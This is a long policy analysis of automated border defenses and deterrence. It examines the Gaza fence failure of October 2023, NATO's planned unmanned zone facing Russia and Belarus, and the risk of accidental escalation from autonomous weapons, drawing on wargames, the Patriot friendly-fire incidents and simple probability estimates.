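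In the months before the attack, soldiers at the observation posts had also reported men studying the fence with maps and groups carrying out what looked like military drills. Hamas had tested explosives against the fence, but the regional command did not pass the details to the directorate that built it. In 2022 military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan that largely matched the later attack. A non-commissioned officer in the army's signals intelligence unit warned about the plan more than once, and The Jerusalem Post reports that her superior dismissed a large invasion as a fantasy.

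One of the army's inquiries found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance. Yet Zitun also reports at least ten warning signs in the two years before it. Both can be true only if officers saw the signs and interpreted them as something else, as the rest of the evidence suggests. Military intelligence believed that Hamas did not want a large war. BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* quotes the army's admission that there was no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?" Better cameras would not have solved this problem, because the people watching the existing ones had already reported much of what mattered.

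A correct reading might not have been enough either. The army judged that if its intelligence directorate had changed its assessment that night, it would have raised the alert for a local raid, not a war. At about 3:30 a.m., the regional commander mentioned a possible raid, but according to Israel National News, the order was to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas.

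### Stopping the attack

In May 2021 Hamas made several small attempts to enter Israel, and the soldiers and sensors on the border stopped them easily. The chance that a defense defeats an attack, d, was high against a handful of men and close to zero against thousands. The army took its success in 2021 as a sign that it could stop attacks of any size, though it had only been tested against small raids.

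A thin line can work if it delays the attacker until reinforcements come. In Gaza the attackers got through the fence in minutes, while the first reinforcements took more than two hours to arrive. Suppose a line holds with probability 0.7 if a warning brings troops up in time, and 0.05 if it does not. To reach the 0.44 required for deterrence in the earlier worked example, the chance of a timely warning must be at least 0.6. An attacker can lower that chance through deception, as Hamas did for years by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad and by leaving a false trail for Israeli electronic surveillance.

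Having soldiers at a position did not guarantee that it would hold. The outpost at Nahal Oz fell, and attackers killed 15 of the 22 soldiers trapped in its burning barracks. But at Kibbutz Erez, a farming village, eight armed residents with rifles and very little ammunition held off 20 to 30 attackers for three hours. People who had their own weapons and could see the enemy kept fighting after the network had failed. There were too few successful defenses to say how much difference another thousand soldiers would have made.

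Some of the weakness came from a lack of money. The Jerusalem Post reports that officers in the Gaza Division asked to replace the outdated machine guns with naval-style cannons, but their superiors refused because of the budget. A proposed exercise in which a mock Hamas force would try to breach the wall was apparently never carried out. A better-funded and honestly tested line would have done better, but it seems very unlikely to have stopped 5,000 men without many more soldiers behind it.

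Guns that chose their own targets, if the drones had missed them, would have kept firing when the control room went silent, but they would have been firing into a crowd. Shortly before eight o'clock, the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif called on Gaza's civilians to join in, and by then attackers were starting to take hostages back across the border. At about 10:30 the air force told its pilots to fire on anything moving there. Pilots hesitated for fear of hitting hostages, but an autonomous gun with the same instruction would not have hesitated.

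### Commitment

Nobody could seriously doubt that Israel would respond. It declared a state of alert for war at 8:25, while attackers were still inside its villages, and then fought a campaign that had killed at least 48,365 people in Gaza by February 2025, according to the territory's Hamas-run health ministry. Israel was defending itself, as South Korea does at its fence, so the deaths of border guards hardly mattered to its decision to respond. Hamas also killed hundreds of civilians that morning, so the case cannot show how Israel would have responded to losing only soldiers or only machines. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the hostage effect.

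The attack shows that near-certain retaliation can fail to deter. Hamas knew that Israel would hit back and attacked anyway. Zitun explains this with the army's findings that the 2021 war had convinced Hamas that Israel was weak, and that by July 2023 Hamas had a plan, coordinated with Hezbollah and Iran, to destroy the country. The threat of war does little to deter a group that is already planning one, and a garrison would have had the same problem as the automated defenses.

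The Gaza case has one indirect link to the hostage effect. Brigadier General Eran Ortal, who ran an Israeli military research center, thinks that the barrier and Iron Dome, the system that shoots down rockets, helped governments avoid war in Gaza while Hamas grew stronger. Eviatar Matania, a professor of security studies, asked Globes what legitimacy a leader would have for going to war when no citizens had been harmed. On this argument, defenses that prevent deaths also lower a, what a government loses by ignoring an attack, for each small attack they absorb. This is the judgment of officers and scholars, not a measured effect, but it is consistent with how governments respond to losing a drone.

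### Did the barrier thin the line?

The army's own inquiry found that confidence in the barrier led to fewer troops along the border, though the army had no obvious interest in blaming its own reasoning. Globes reports that cameras and other electronics replaced units in the area. Amir Tibon, a journalist who lived in Nahal Oz, remembers combat soldiers stationed in every border community when he arrived in 2014, and blames the "fancy underground obstacle" for their disappearance.

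Other causes also reduced the number of soldiers near Gaza, though. Globes itself reports that the army began cutting the guard in the villages right after the 2014 war, years before the barrier was complete. The army also sent troops to the West Bank to protect settlements and fight new militant groups, and *IDF internal report shows false assumptions, outdated strategies made Israel vulnerable* (Weiss, 2025) says that it sent troops to the northern border too. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. The date also partly explains the empty posts, since 7 October was a Saturday and a Jewish holiday. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that a single guard was on duty at the Nahal Oz outpost, where planners assumed that attacks came on weekdays.

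Israel would probably have cut troops along the border whatever fence it had, because it believed Hamas was deterred. The barrier's most likely role was to make the cuts look safe, which left officers who might have resisted them with weaker arguments. Even this limited role should worry any government that automates a border because it is short of soldiers. It will be under pressure from the start to move troops elsewhere, and a good record against small raids will seem to justify doing so.

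### What Israel has changed

The biggest change is that soldiers are now in front of the fence, whereas in 2023 the machines were in front with a few soldiers behind. Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces withdrew to the Yellow Line, which runs inside Gaza, and they still hold it as a buffer for the Israeli villages. On 1 December 2026 the army announced that it had finished a trench and embankment, which drones cannot switch off, along the southern part of the line, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF fortifies Gaza's Yellow Line with new defensive barrier*. It is still working in the north. Part of this barrier runs through places where Palestinian communities once stood.

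Israel continues to invest in the fence. This autumn the Defense Ministry began strengthening its gates, protecting it against winter floods and adding secured openings so that troops can cross quickly. The ministry is also adding defenses against low-flying drones, including the fiber-optic-guided type that Hezbollah used in Lebanon, and preparing for new early-warning sensors. After the Nahal Oz inquiry, the army recommended fortifying outposts and moving surveillance soldiers farther from the border. *How October 7 reshaped the IDF* (Israel National News, 2026) also reports sweeping changes to defense doctrine, readiness plans and command structure.

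Critics quoted in The Yeshiva World's *Border Controversy* ask what doctrine the rebuilt fence is supposed to serve. "We saw what the fence was worth on October 7," an unnamed official said. The planned upgrades address some of the failures that day, especially the drones. It is at least as important that a second command center be able to take over if the first one falls, and a stronger gate would not help with that.

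### How far the comparison goes

Hamas had no tanks or air force, so a state could have hit the barrier much harder. But its men lived among two million other people within a short drive of the fence and, unlike an invading army, did not have to assemble where satellites would notice them. Still, Israel's experience suggests that detecting an enemy is not enough.

Israel was also defending its own border, with villages less than two kilometers behind it in places. The attackers came to kill and capture people, and an hour was enough for that. Where the land behind a fence is empty, a defender can give up some of it while waiting for reinforcements, and pilots have fewer civilians to avoid. The same machines could do better there than around Gaza. But a distant guarantor can more easily decide that emptier land is not worth a war.

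## NATO's planned autonomous zone facing Russia and Belarus

Israel was always going to fight for the villages behind its fence, but the defense of NATO's border with Russia and Belarus depends partly on the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada, whose own towns are far from it. NATO has spent a decade trying to convince Russia that these countries would fight anyway. It first deployed small battalions, then enlarged some of them to brigades, and now plans to put a zone of automated defenses in front of them.

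### Four battalions and sixty hours

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO members agreed to station a multinational battalion in each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The troops arrived in 2017, led by Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States respectively. With roughly a thousand soldiers each, the battalions could not have stopped a Russian army, and many commentators called them tripwires. Because the battalions mixed nationalities, an attack would kill soldiers from more countries and put more governments under pressure to respond, though each country would lose fewer people.

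*Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), by the RAND analysts David Shlapak and Michael Johnson, describes a series of wargames they ran in 2014 and 2015 to test a light defense of the Baltic states. Players used the forces that NATO could get there at about a week's notice. Russian forces never needed more than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga. NATO would then have had to choose between a bloody counteroffensive, a threat to escalate and accepting the loss of the Baltic states as a fait accompli, at least for a time.

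Shlapak and Johnson estimated that about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armor, could prevent such a quick defeat if they had air and artillery support and were ready when the fighting began. The four battalions that NATO sent add up to little more than one brigade. In the worked example's terms, they raised p, the expected chance of a response, but barely raised d, the chance of stopping the attack.

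The 60-hour estimate may overstate the strength of the Russian army, which failed to take Kyiv in 2022. But Ukraine had far more soldiers than the three Baltic states combined, so that failure does not show that Riga would have held.

### Larger forces, fewer Americans near the border

The invasion of Ukraine made a tripwire harder to justify to the people living behind it. In June 2022 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that under NATO's plans her country would be overrun and liberated only after 180 days. NATO set up more battalions that year and agreed to enlarge them to brigades where necessary. It now has nine battlegroups under its command.

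Germany has gone furthest, building up a brigade in Lithuania which it aims to expand to about 4,800 soldiers by the end of 2027. This is its first permanent deployment of that size abroad since the Second World War. Soldiers can bring their families, which makes the deployment harder to undo. The brigade's main base, at Rūdninkai, is within about 30 kilometers of Belarus. In Latvia, the Canadian-led brigade has about 3,000 troops from 14 countries, according to YAC News' *Canadian-led NATO brigade moves its full strength in Latvia* (2026).

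American troop numbers have been much less steady. In June 2026 General Christopher Donahue, the American who commands NATO's land forces, promised that the United States would stand with its allies in defending the Baltic states, according to *US will stand with European allies in defence of Baltics* (The Straits Times, 2026). Within weeks, Estonia's defense minister revealed that several hundred American soldiers had quietly left the country, leaving fewer than 100, about a sixth of the number the previous winter. Another 1,000 reportedly left Lithuania in June without replacements. *Quiet U.S. pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* (Apps, 2026) traces these withdrawals to Washington's decision to cancel a movement of some 5,000 troops to Poland.

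American policy on Poland was hard to follow. The Pentagon halted the deployment of a 4,200-soldier brigade to Poland, and a week later President Trump announced that he was sending 5,000 troops, according to ABC News' *In apparent reversal, Trump says he's sending 5,000 troops to Poland* (2026). In July, Apps still described the brigade's deployment as canceled.

The direction may have changed again in the autumn. Lithuania's defense minister said in September that two American battalions, one of them with Abrams tanks, would arrive by the end of October. Großwald's *Two US Battalions to Lithuania by the End of October* (2026) reports that they would bring about 1,000 soldiers for nine months, and that the minister also proposed a permanent American base. The United States has roughly 80,000 troops in Europe. Allies once feared a cut of 25,000 but now expect one of about 5,000, mostly in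 Germany, with more forces going to the eastern flank, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). The decision is up to Trump, but a cut of that size would bring the total close to 76,000, the level below which Congress requires the Pentagon to consult allies and analyze the risks.

One possible explanation for the summer withdrawals, according to Apps, is that Washington wants fewer forces "in harm's way" if fighting spreads to NATO territory. That would deliberately weaken the hostage effect, like the removal of analysts from intelligence flights after North Korea shot down the EC-121. This is only a conjecture, and a canceled rotation is a simpler explanation, but Russian planners can make the same conjecture. NATO's eastern members are already preparing to fight the first days of a war largely alone, according to a Politico report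 summarized in РБК-Україна's *Країни східного флангу НАТО зміцнюють оборону під новий сценарій* (2026).

### A strip for machines

Donahue presented a different way to strengthen the border at a conference in Germany in July 2025. NATO calls it the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. Much of what the public knows about it comes from two sets of interviews. Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, of NATO's land command in Turkey, spoke to the German newspaper Welt am Sonntag in January 2026, and other officers spoke to the defense news site C4ISRNET during exercises in Latvia in May. NATO paid for the C4ISRNET reporter's travel and accommodation.

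The first part is a network of sensors. AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026) reports that Lowin described sensors on the ground, in the air, in space and in computer networks that would cover several thousand kilometers and inform every NATO member in real time. Brigadier General Chris Gent, Lowin's colleague at the land command, wants the network to connect thousands of sensors and weapons so that a sensor in one country can trigger a weapon in another.

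The second part is a strip along the border where only machines would operate. An invader would meet armed drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air defenses before meeting any soldiers. Gent told C4ISRNET that the machines would be "absorbing that risk". NATO has not settled the strip's width, which will vary with the terrain. In Ukraine, drones quickly find and attack anything that moves in an area that can extend 15 kilometers or more from the line of contact.

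Behind the strip, infantry, tanks and artillery would fight much as they do now. Lowin said NATO would not reduce troop numbers, because unmanned systems alone cannot deter or stop an enemy for long, according to MIA's *NATO to boost eastern flank stockpiles, deploy robotic defences* (2026). He also promised "noticeably larger stockpiles" in the countries that border Russia, according to Bondarieva and Tyshchenko's *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus*. The depots would rearm the machines and equip the troops. YAC News reports that Russia launched 433 drones at Ukraine in a single night this autumn, so the depots would have to be large.

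Lowin insisted that people would decide on any use of lethal force. Gent acknowledged more openly that NATO members differ in how far they allow sensors to fire weapons on their own, and said they have begun to argue about it because of drones that stray over their territory in peacetime. If Estonia allowed a quick automatic response and Latvia did not, an Estonian radar could not make a Latvian launcher fire any faster than Latvia's rules permitted. An attacker would have reason to find the country with the slowest rules and cross there. NATO cannot simply impose a common rule, because each member decides whether and how to take part, as Lowin explained in an interview excerpted in UNN's *Deterring Russia*.

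### What exists in December 2026

Most of the zone is still only planned, and NATO's goal for 2027 has narrowed. In January, Welt am Sonntag reported that NATO aimed to have the whole system working by the end of 2027. *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports that Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun of the land command, speaking at a conference in Wiesbaden on 3 December, set a 2027 goal of only an initial capability against drones.

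| Part of the plan | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common software platform | NATO has completed one development milestone |
| Network against drones | Initial capability due in 2027, with no published dates for individual Latvian sites |
| Ground robots and linked sensors | Trials in Lithuania and Finland in 2025 and in Latvia in 2026, and test programs in Poland and Romania |
| Strip where only machines operate | A concept, with no settled width |
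| Larger stocks near the border | Announced in January 2026 |
| Ditches and other obstacles | The Baltic states are building them |
| Allied troops behind the strip | Present, with the German brigade still growing |

NATO plans to start the system in Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria and hopes eventually to extend it to all 32 members, according to Lenta.ru's *НАТО запланировало развернуть «автономную зону» на границах России к 2027 году* (2026), a Russian summary of an American report. Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria border neither Russia nor Belarus, while Norway, which borders Russia, is not in the first group. This selection makes sense for a network against drones, which can reach Romania by flying over Ukraine, but not for the first stage of a line against infantry.

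A network that shoots down every drone would not stop 200 men crossing a river in boats. A line that could stop them needs weapons that hit ground targets, permission to use those weapons and people to repair them in winter. Exercises have so far tested only parts of such a line. German forces used ground vehicles and defenses against drones in Lithuania, the trial in Finland concentrated on connecting equipment, and a Latvian brigade worked with ground robots in May. In October about 20,000 troops took part in Avenger Triad, a simulation of a crisis on the eastern border. *NATO rehearses response to attack on eastern border in Germany* (2026) describes a command center that processed incoming information with artificial intelligence. Such an exercise tests how headquarters perform, but not whether robots survive jamming.

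Time is a bigger constraint than money. NATO (2026) put planned investment in counter-drone defenses at more than $40 billion over five years, and in November it opened an online marketplace to speed up purchases. But only a third of the European Union's counter-drone programs will deliver by 2030, according to a leaked report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026). The EU's programs are separate from NATO's initiative, but many of the same governments and manufacturers have to deliver both.

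### Soldiers farther back

Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told C4ISRNET that NATO had moved from the tripwire to "deterrence by punishment and denial". This describes the plan's purpose well, but the troops behind the zone would still act as a tripwire, only farther from the border. A Russian army advancing on Riga or Vilnius would have to fight Canadians or Germans, and their governments would face the same pressure as before.

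The zone may not move NATO's troops much farther back than they are now. The brigade in Latvia has its main base at Ādaži, near Riga, roughly 200 kilometers from Russia. In its largest deployment exercise so far, this autumn, it allowed eight days to move about 3,000 soldiers and 1,000 pieces of equipment to eastern Latvia by road and rail, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO brigade to deploy 3,000 troops in eastern Latvia exercise* (2026), though it could surely move faster in an emergency. Even if the whole brigade stood along Latvia's 450-kilometer or so frontier with Russia and Belarus, there would be fewer than seven soldiers per kilometer, about half as many as Israel had behind the Gaza fence.

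The machines would therefore mostly take over ground where the guarantors have no soldiers. As at the Korean fence, they would replace local soldiers and border guards defending their own country. The guarantors would lose part of the hostage effect only if they used the zone to justify keeping their brigades farther back or sending fewer soldiers. Lowin's promise not to cut troops is a reasonable safeguard for now, but in Israel a barrier that seemed to work made troop cuts look safe.

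NATO also wants the zone to give commanders much more time for strategic decisions. That and preserving the strength of regular units are the main aims of a NATO paper on the initiative that the German newspaper Bild obtained in July 2026, according to a summary in BlackSeaNews' *НАТО готовит высокотехнологичный щит от угроз РФ на восточных рубежах*. As with a Korean fence that held for a day, the brigade in Latvia could use the time to start moving east, but the Canadian government could also use it to decide against sending its soldiers.

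The network could also commit governments by linking their sensors and weapons. American officers want "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank", in the words of Major General Christopher Norrie (quoted in Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). If a Finnish sensor guided a Polish rocket onto a Russian column in Estonia, three countries would be in the fight within minutes. Russia might then strike back at all three, which would put pressure on them to fight even without a foreign garrison in Estonia. But a government could still stay out by refusing permission to use its systems, and Russia cannot see from across the border what each government has permitted.

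### A strip to nibble at

Murray worries most about a small attack, in which "a gambling Putin" sends in some forces and bets that NATO will not react, "nibbling a bit of any of our countries". A strip without soldiers seems vulnerable to this, because Russia could enter it, destroy the machines and stop before reaching anyone whose death would matter in Berlin or Washington.

In the worked example, much depends on where the attackers stop. Suppose the machines belong to the guarantor, so losing them alone gives a p of 0.15, while the deaths of the guarantor's soldiers would raise p to 0.6. If q is again the chance that the attack kills those soldiers, then p = 0.15 + 0.45q.

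| Where the attack stops | q | p | d needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the machine strip | 0 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Just beyond it | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| At the capital | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Russia would be deterred from a drive on the capital even if the zone never stopped anyone. The machines would have to deter a small land grab by themselves, but they are fairly well suited to stopping small forces. The Gaza barrier easily stopped handfuls of men in 2021, before thousands overran it in 2023. A force small enough for Russia to gamble is also small enough for drones and artillery to destroy, and it would have to bring its food and ammunition through ground where, as a Latvian major told C4ISRNET about Ukraine, "any movement is destroyed". If Russia expected to lose the force and gain nothing, it would have no reason to try to seize the strip, however NATO's governments reacted to the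 loss of their robots.

This reply is strong if the zone exists and its weapons have permission to fire, but it also depends on what Russia wants. The table assumes that the guarantor values a border strip as much as the whole ally, at 6. If the strip is worth only 4 to the guarantor, p falls to zero. If the land is also worth only 3 to Russia instead of 10, a d of 0.38 is still enough to deter. But Russia might instead want to show that NATO does not defend its members, which could be worth the full 10 even if the land itself has no value to Russia. The required d then rises to 0.67.

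NATO's governments can also see that their reputation would suffer as much as Russia's would gain, so they have reason to value the strip well above the price of its timber. Schelling thought the American commitment to Berlin rested mainly on such reasoning. It is uncertain whether 32 governments would reason this way over a few square kilometers, since the first reports would probably describe the incident as minor and each government may decide for itself what help to send.

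Russia could also probe with machines. Gent cited press reports that Ukraine captured a position in April using only unmanned systems. If Russia sent robots into a strip defended by robots, nobody would die, and Russia would lose little if the attempt failed. In the earlier calculation, expendable drones raised the d that the defense needed from 0.44 to 0.8. Each attempt would also show Russian officers where the sensors were and how quickly the weapons reacted. An unmanned probe suits a demonstration better than a conquest, because machines are less useful for governing a captured town.

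If Russia seized the land, retaking it could be harder than in the past because allied soldiers would have to cross fields watched by Russian drones. Murray suggests stopping the attackers earlier. He said Estonia does not want any Russian soldiers on its territory, so the kill zone could lie on the Russian side of the border. Estonia has also bought Chunmoo rocket launchers with a range of 290 kilometers.

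These rockets matter for commitment because Estonia would fire them in its own defense. In the first row of the table, the machines never stop the attacker, and it expects to gain 4. A certain loss of more than 4 from Estonian rockets would therefore deter it without a guarantor's help. But a small country would think hard before firing at a nuclear power over an empty strip. Firing before the attackers crossed would also risk mistaking an exercise for an invasion. Estonia's decision would depend partly on whether it expected its allies to follow.

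People live along parts of the border. Narva, a mostly Russian-speaking Estonian city of about 50,000, is across a river from Russia. NATO cannot keep people out of Narva, and guns that fired at anyone crossing the river would have the same problem that automated guns would have had in Berlin. Western officers have discussed Narva for years as a target for a small Russian land grab, so the zone would be weakest in one of the places where NATO most needs it.

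Allied patrols could cover much of this gap. With machines already in the strip, p passes the deterrence threshold of 0.25 once q is above about 0.22. If the attacker believed that an attack had at least a one-in-four chance of killing German or British soldiers, and could not predict when it would, a small land grab would not be worthwhile even if the machines failed. Patrols would require far fewer people than a manned border, but the zone would no longer be free of humans, and commanders would have to accept that some soldiers on patrol might die.

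### Sensors and soldiers for a Ukrainian ceasefire

Plans to secure a ceasefire in Ukraine divide monitoring and troop deployment between countries. In January 2026 Britain and France declared they would send troops after a ceasefire, while the United States would lead the monitoring with drones, sensors and satellites. By late 2026 there was no ceasefire. The Straits Times reports that Russia rejects Western troops in Ukraine and that the United States says a lack of trust is holding back the talks. It also reports President Zelensky's account of an American proposal that Ukraine give up territory in exchange for joining NATO. Monitoring would be a good way to show who broke a ceasefire, but shooting down a drone would give Washington little reason to fight. European troops would commit their governments more firmly, but they would be stationed away from the front, so Russia could retake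 a village without killing any of them. Ukraine's army would have to stop such an attack, and the European troops would be most useful for deterring a renewed march on Kyiv or Odesa.

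## Accidental escalation on automated borders

If an automated gun kills a soldier on the other side of the border by mistake, that soldier's government may hit back, and the two countries may end up at war although neither government wanted it. This is called inadvertent escalation. Garrisons carry the same risk, because soldiers also fire by mistake. But a fault in shared software can cause the same mistake at every post along the border before an officer can stop it.

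### RAND's wargame

The wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored how this might happen. In its scenario, China had become the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would bring escalation at machine speed. The team had also speculated that robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care.

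Fukuda (2020), writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the moves. The Chinese side relied on "Laoshi", a central AI system that supported its decisions.

| Move | What it destroyed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi | Nothing | Little, because the carrier was not very modern |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with missile defenses on full autonomy | Nothing | China watches |
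| On its AI's direction, China sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | Nothing | The Americans see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
| China uses submarines and drones to keep Japanese merchant ships in port | An unmanned cargo ship | Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots at those forces | Unmanned aircraft | Japan and the United States sink a Chinese submarine and its crew |
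| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | Ships and lives | The fleets withdraw, and China declares victory |

The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation, but the list of moves in its game points at least as much to two other causes. The Americans could not work out the purpose of a blockade of a single port. The Chinese side may have thought unmanned ships and aircraft were safe to attack because nobody would be killed. After the second loss of an unmanned system, the other side killed a crew. Lin-Greenberg expected repeated drone losses to bring a stronger response than a single loss, and in this game they did.

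In the RAND game, crewed systems seemed to deter better than unmanned ones, which fits the hostage effect. But players did not necessarily see replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones as a weaker commitment. They also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve, though this signal had no visible effect, at least near the Senkakus.

Fukuda also reports RAND's comparison of the two sides. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and put machines at the front, which makes escalation less likely because people can stop and a lost machine gives less reason to retaliate. China left more decisions to machines and had people at the front, which makes escalation more likely. South Korea's remotely operated guns resemble the American and Japanese arrangement. In the game, the drawback of that arrangement was that China kept the initiative, but a country guarding a fixed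 border has to let the other side move first anyway.

A single game shows that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the blockade or not fired.

### How an accident could start

An automated defense can cause accidental escalation by mistaking something harmless for a threat. On 22 March 2003, at the start of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. According to FlightGlobal, the battery was working on its own because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, and its newly trained operators fired in "perceived self-defence".

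According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force's inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification signal failed, and the battery lacked the codes to read a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery also used generic criteria to tell missiles from aircraft, and it had no data indicating that a missile threat was unlikely because Iraq had no aircraft flying.

Another Patriot then destroyed an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that phase of the war, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT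 Technology Review). *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem to an earlier disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software.

A weapon can also hit its intended target and kill people who meant no harm. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls that on 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. People made that decision, but a machine following a simple rule about intruders would make such decisions more often. If South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun fired by itself, it could, without malfunctioning, kill a lost soldier or a defector who did not know the access code.

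Two automated systems could also trigger each other. Leys compares this to the "flash crashes" that people have blamed on Wall Street's trading programs, which sell in response to each other's sales faster than anyone can follow. No comparable exchange between two armies is on record. The nearest case may be another Patriot incident from 2003. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes how a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot chose to attack, but an automatic defense could have done the same.

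Whether an exchange of fire between automated defenses dies out depends on how many shots each shot draws in reply. If each draws 0.8 on average, an exchange that starts with one shot ends after an average of five. If each draws 1.2, the exchange tends to grow until somebody stops it. At that rate, if replies come every ten seconds and an officer takes five minutes to intervene, there would be 30 rounds of replies, and the last would average more than 200 shots. In 2020 South Korea took 32 minutes to return fire across its border, an embarrassing delay that nevertheless left plenty of time to consider the response.

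Fixed guns that can only hit people at the fence cannot fire on each other across a four-kilometer zone. The risk of accidental escalation is greater with artillery that automatically fires back at whatever its radar locates, and with armed drones that meet in the air.

Finally, a machine may miss a signal to stop. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Landmines are an extreme example, since they go on killing after an armistice. A more advanced weapon could receive a ceasefire order from its owner, but only if the communications link worked. It would also need to recognize a white flag, or a broadcast from across the border explaining that the last shots were an accident.

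### A rough estimate

Suppose an automated border detects 2,000 people, animals and vehicles a day, and that the chance of wrongful fire is one in a million for each. That gives

2,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 0.73

wrongful shootings a year. If they happen independently, the chance of at least one is about 52 percent in a year and 99.9 percent in ten years. A system that makes the right decision 999,999 times out of a million would therefore almost certainly shoot somebody or something by mistake within a decade.

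An error rate of one in a million may be optimistic. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the 2003 war, and American Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate the border would have a wrongful shooting every ten days. The comparison is loose, because many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot, and war is harder on operators than a quiet frontier. But no government would keep guns switched on if they killed by mistake every ten days, so a border defense left in automatic mode for long would need a much lower error rate than the Patriot's, or far fewer contacts.

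The added danger depends on the share of wrongful shootings that would escalate, meaning that the other side retaliates and the fighting spreads. The next table gives the chance of at least one escalation in ten years if the machines fire alone, and if a person prevents nine in ten wrongful shots.

| Share of wrongful shootings that escalate | Machines fire alone | A person prevents nine in ten |
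|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 77% | 14% |

The assumption that posts make errors independently also matters, because a faulty software update or unusual fog could affect many posts on the same night. For the same average number of shootings, shared failures would concentrate the shootings in fewer nights. A neighboring state may accept one soldier's death as an accident, but ten deaths in one night would look like the start of an attack.

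### What share would escalate

In an accident on an automated border, a machine would kill the other side's soldiers. The mild reactions to lost drones are a poor guide to how that side would respond, because those cases involved only the loss of a machine. A better comparison is the teams in Lin-Greenberg's research that lost a crew, all of which proposed strikes. Their responses probably overstate the danger, since the enemy in his scenario shot the aircraft down on purpose and did not apologize.

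Real accidents have been less dangerous than this comparison suggests. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Iran did not go to war with the United States, and later that month it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. The Korean airliner shot down in 1983 carried about 60 Americans, including a congressman, but the United States did not retaliate by force. The four apparently accidental firings on the Korean border since 2020 led to nothing worse than one short exchange of fire, though they hurt nobody.

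These cases suggest that few such accidents lead to war, but there are too few cases to estimate the rate. If one accident in three led to war, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that four in a row did not. The outcome also depends on the circumstances. Iran was exhausted in 1988, and neither Korea wanted a war over a few stray bullets. During a crisis, with armies on alert and radios jammed, a government would have more reason to think that the first shots were deliberate.

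*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame that comes closer to a border accident. In it, 107 national security experts faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which a weapon on automatic fire misfires and kills Chinese personnel. But the players advised the American side, which had fired, and whether an accident escalates depends first on how the government whose people were killed responds.

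### Doubts about instability

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is skeptical that AI makes crises more dangerous. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* argues that claims about "flash wars" rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames that were not designed to test a hypothesis. That is a fair description of RAND's game. The paper also argues that software can calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty. On a border, sensor records could show a suspicious neighbor that a shooting was a mistake.

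CSIS ran an experiment in early 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, defended an ally against a nuclear-armed rival whose moves were fixed in advance. Some players received an estimate of how far the rival used AI, and the others learned only that this was unknown. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the early crisis or how much nuclear risk they saw. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, the players without the estimate retaliated more forcefully.

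With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only large differences, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Every player also faced a rival that used AI, and CSIS acknowledges that future games should include one without it. The game did not include a weapon that fired by mistake. The most relevant result for a border is the harder response to an unknown system, because a neighbor usually cannot see whether a gun fires only on an operator's command.

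CSIS also argues that software trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. A border gun, however, has to classify whatever is in front of it. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the information that would have made an attack seem unlikely.

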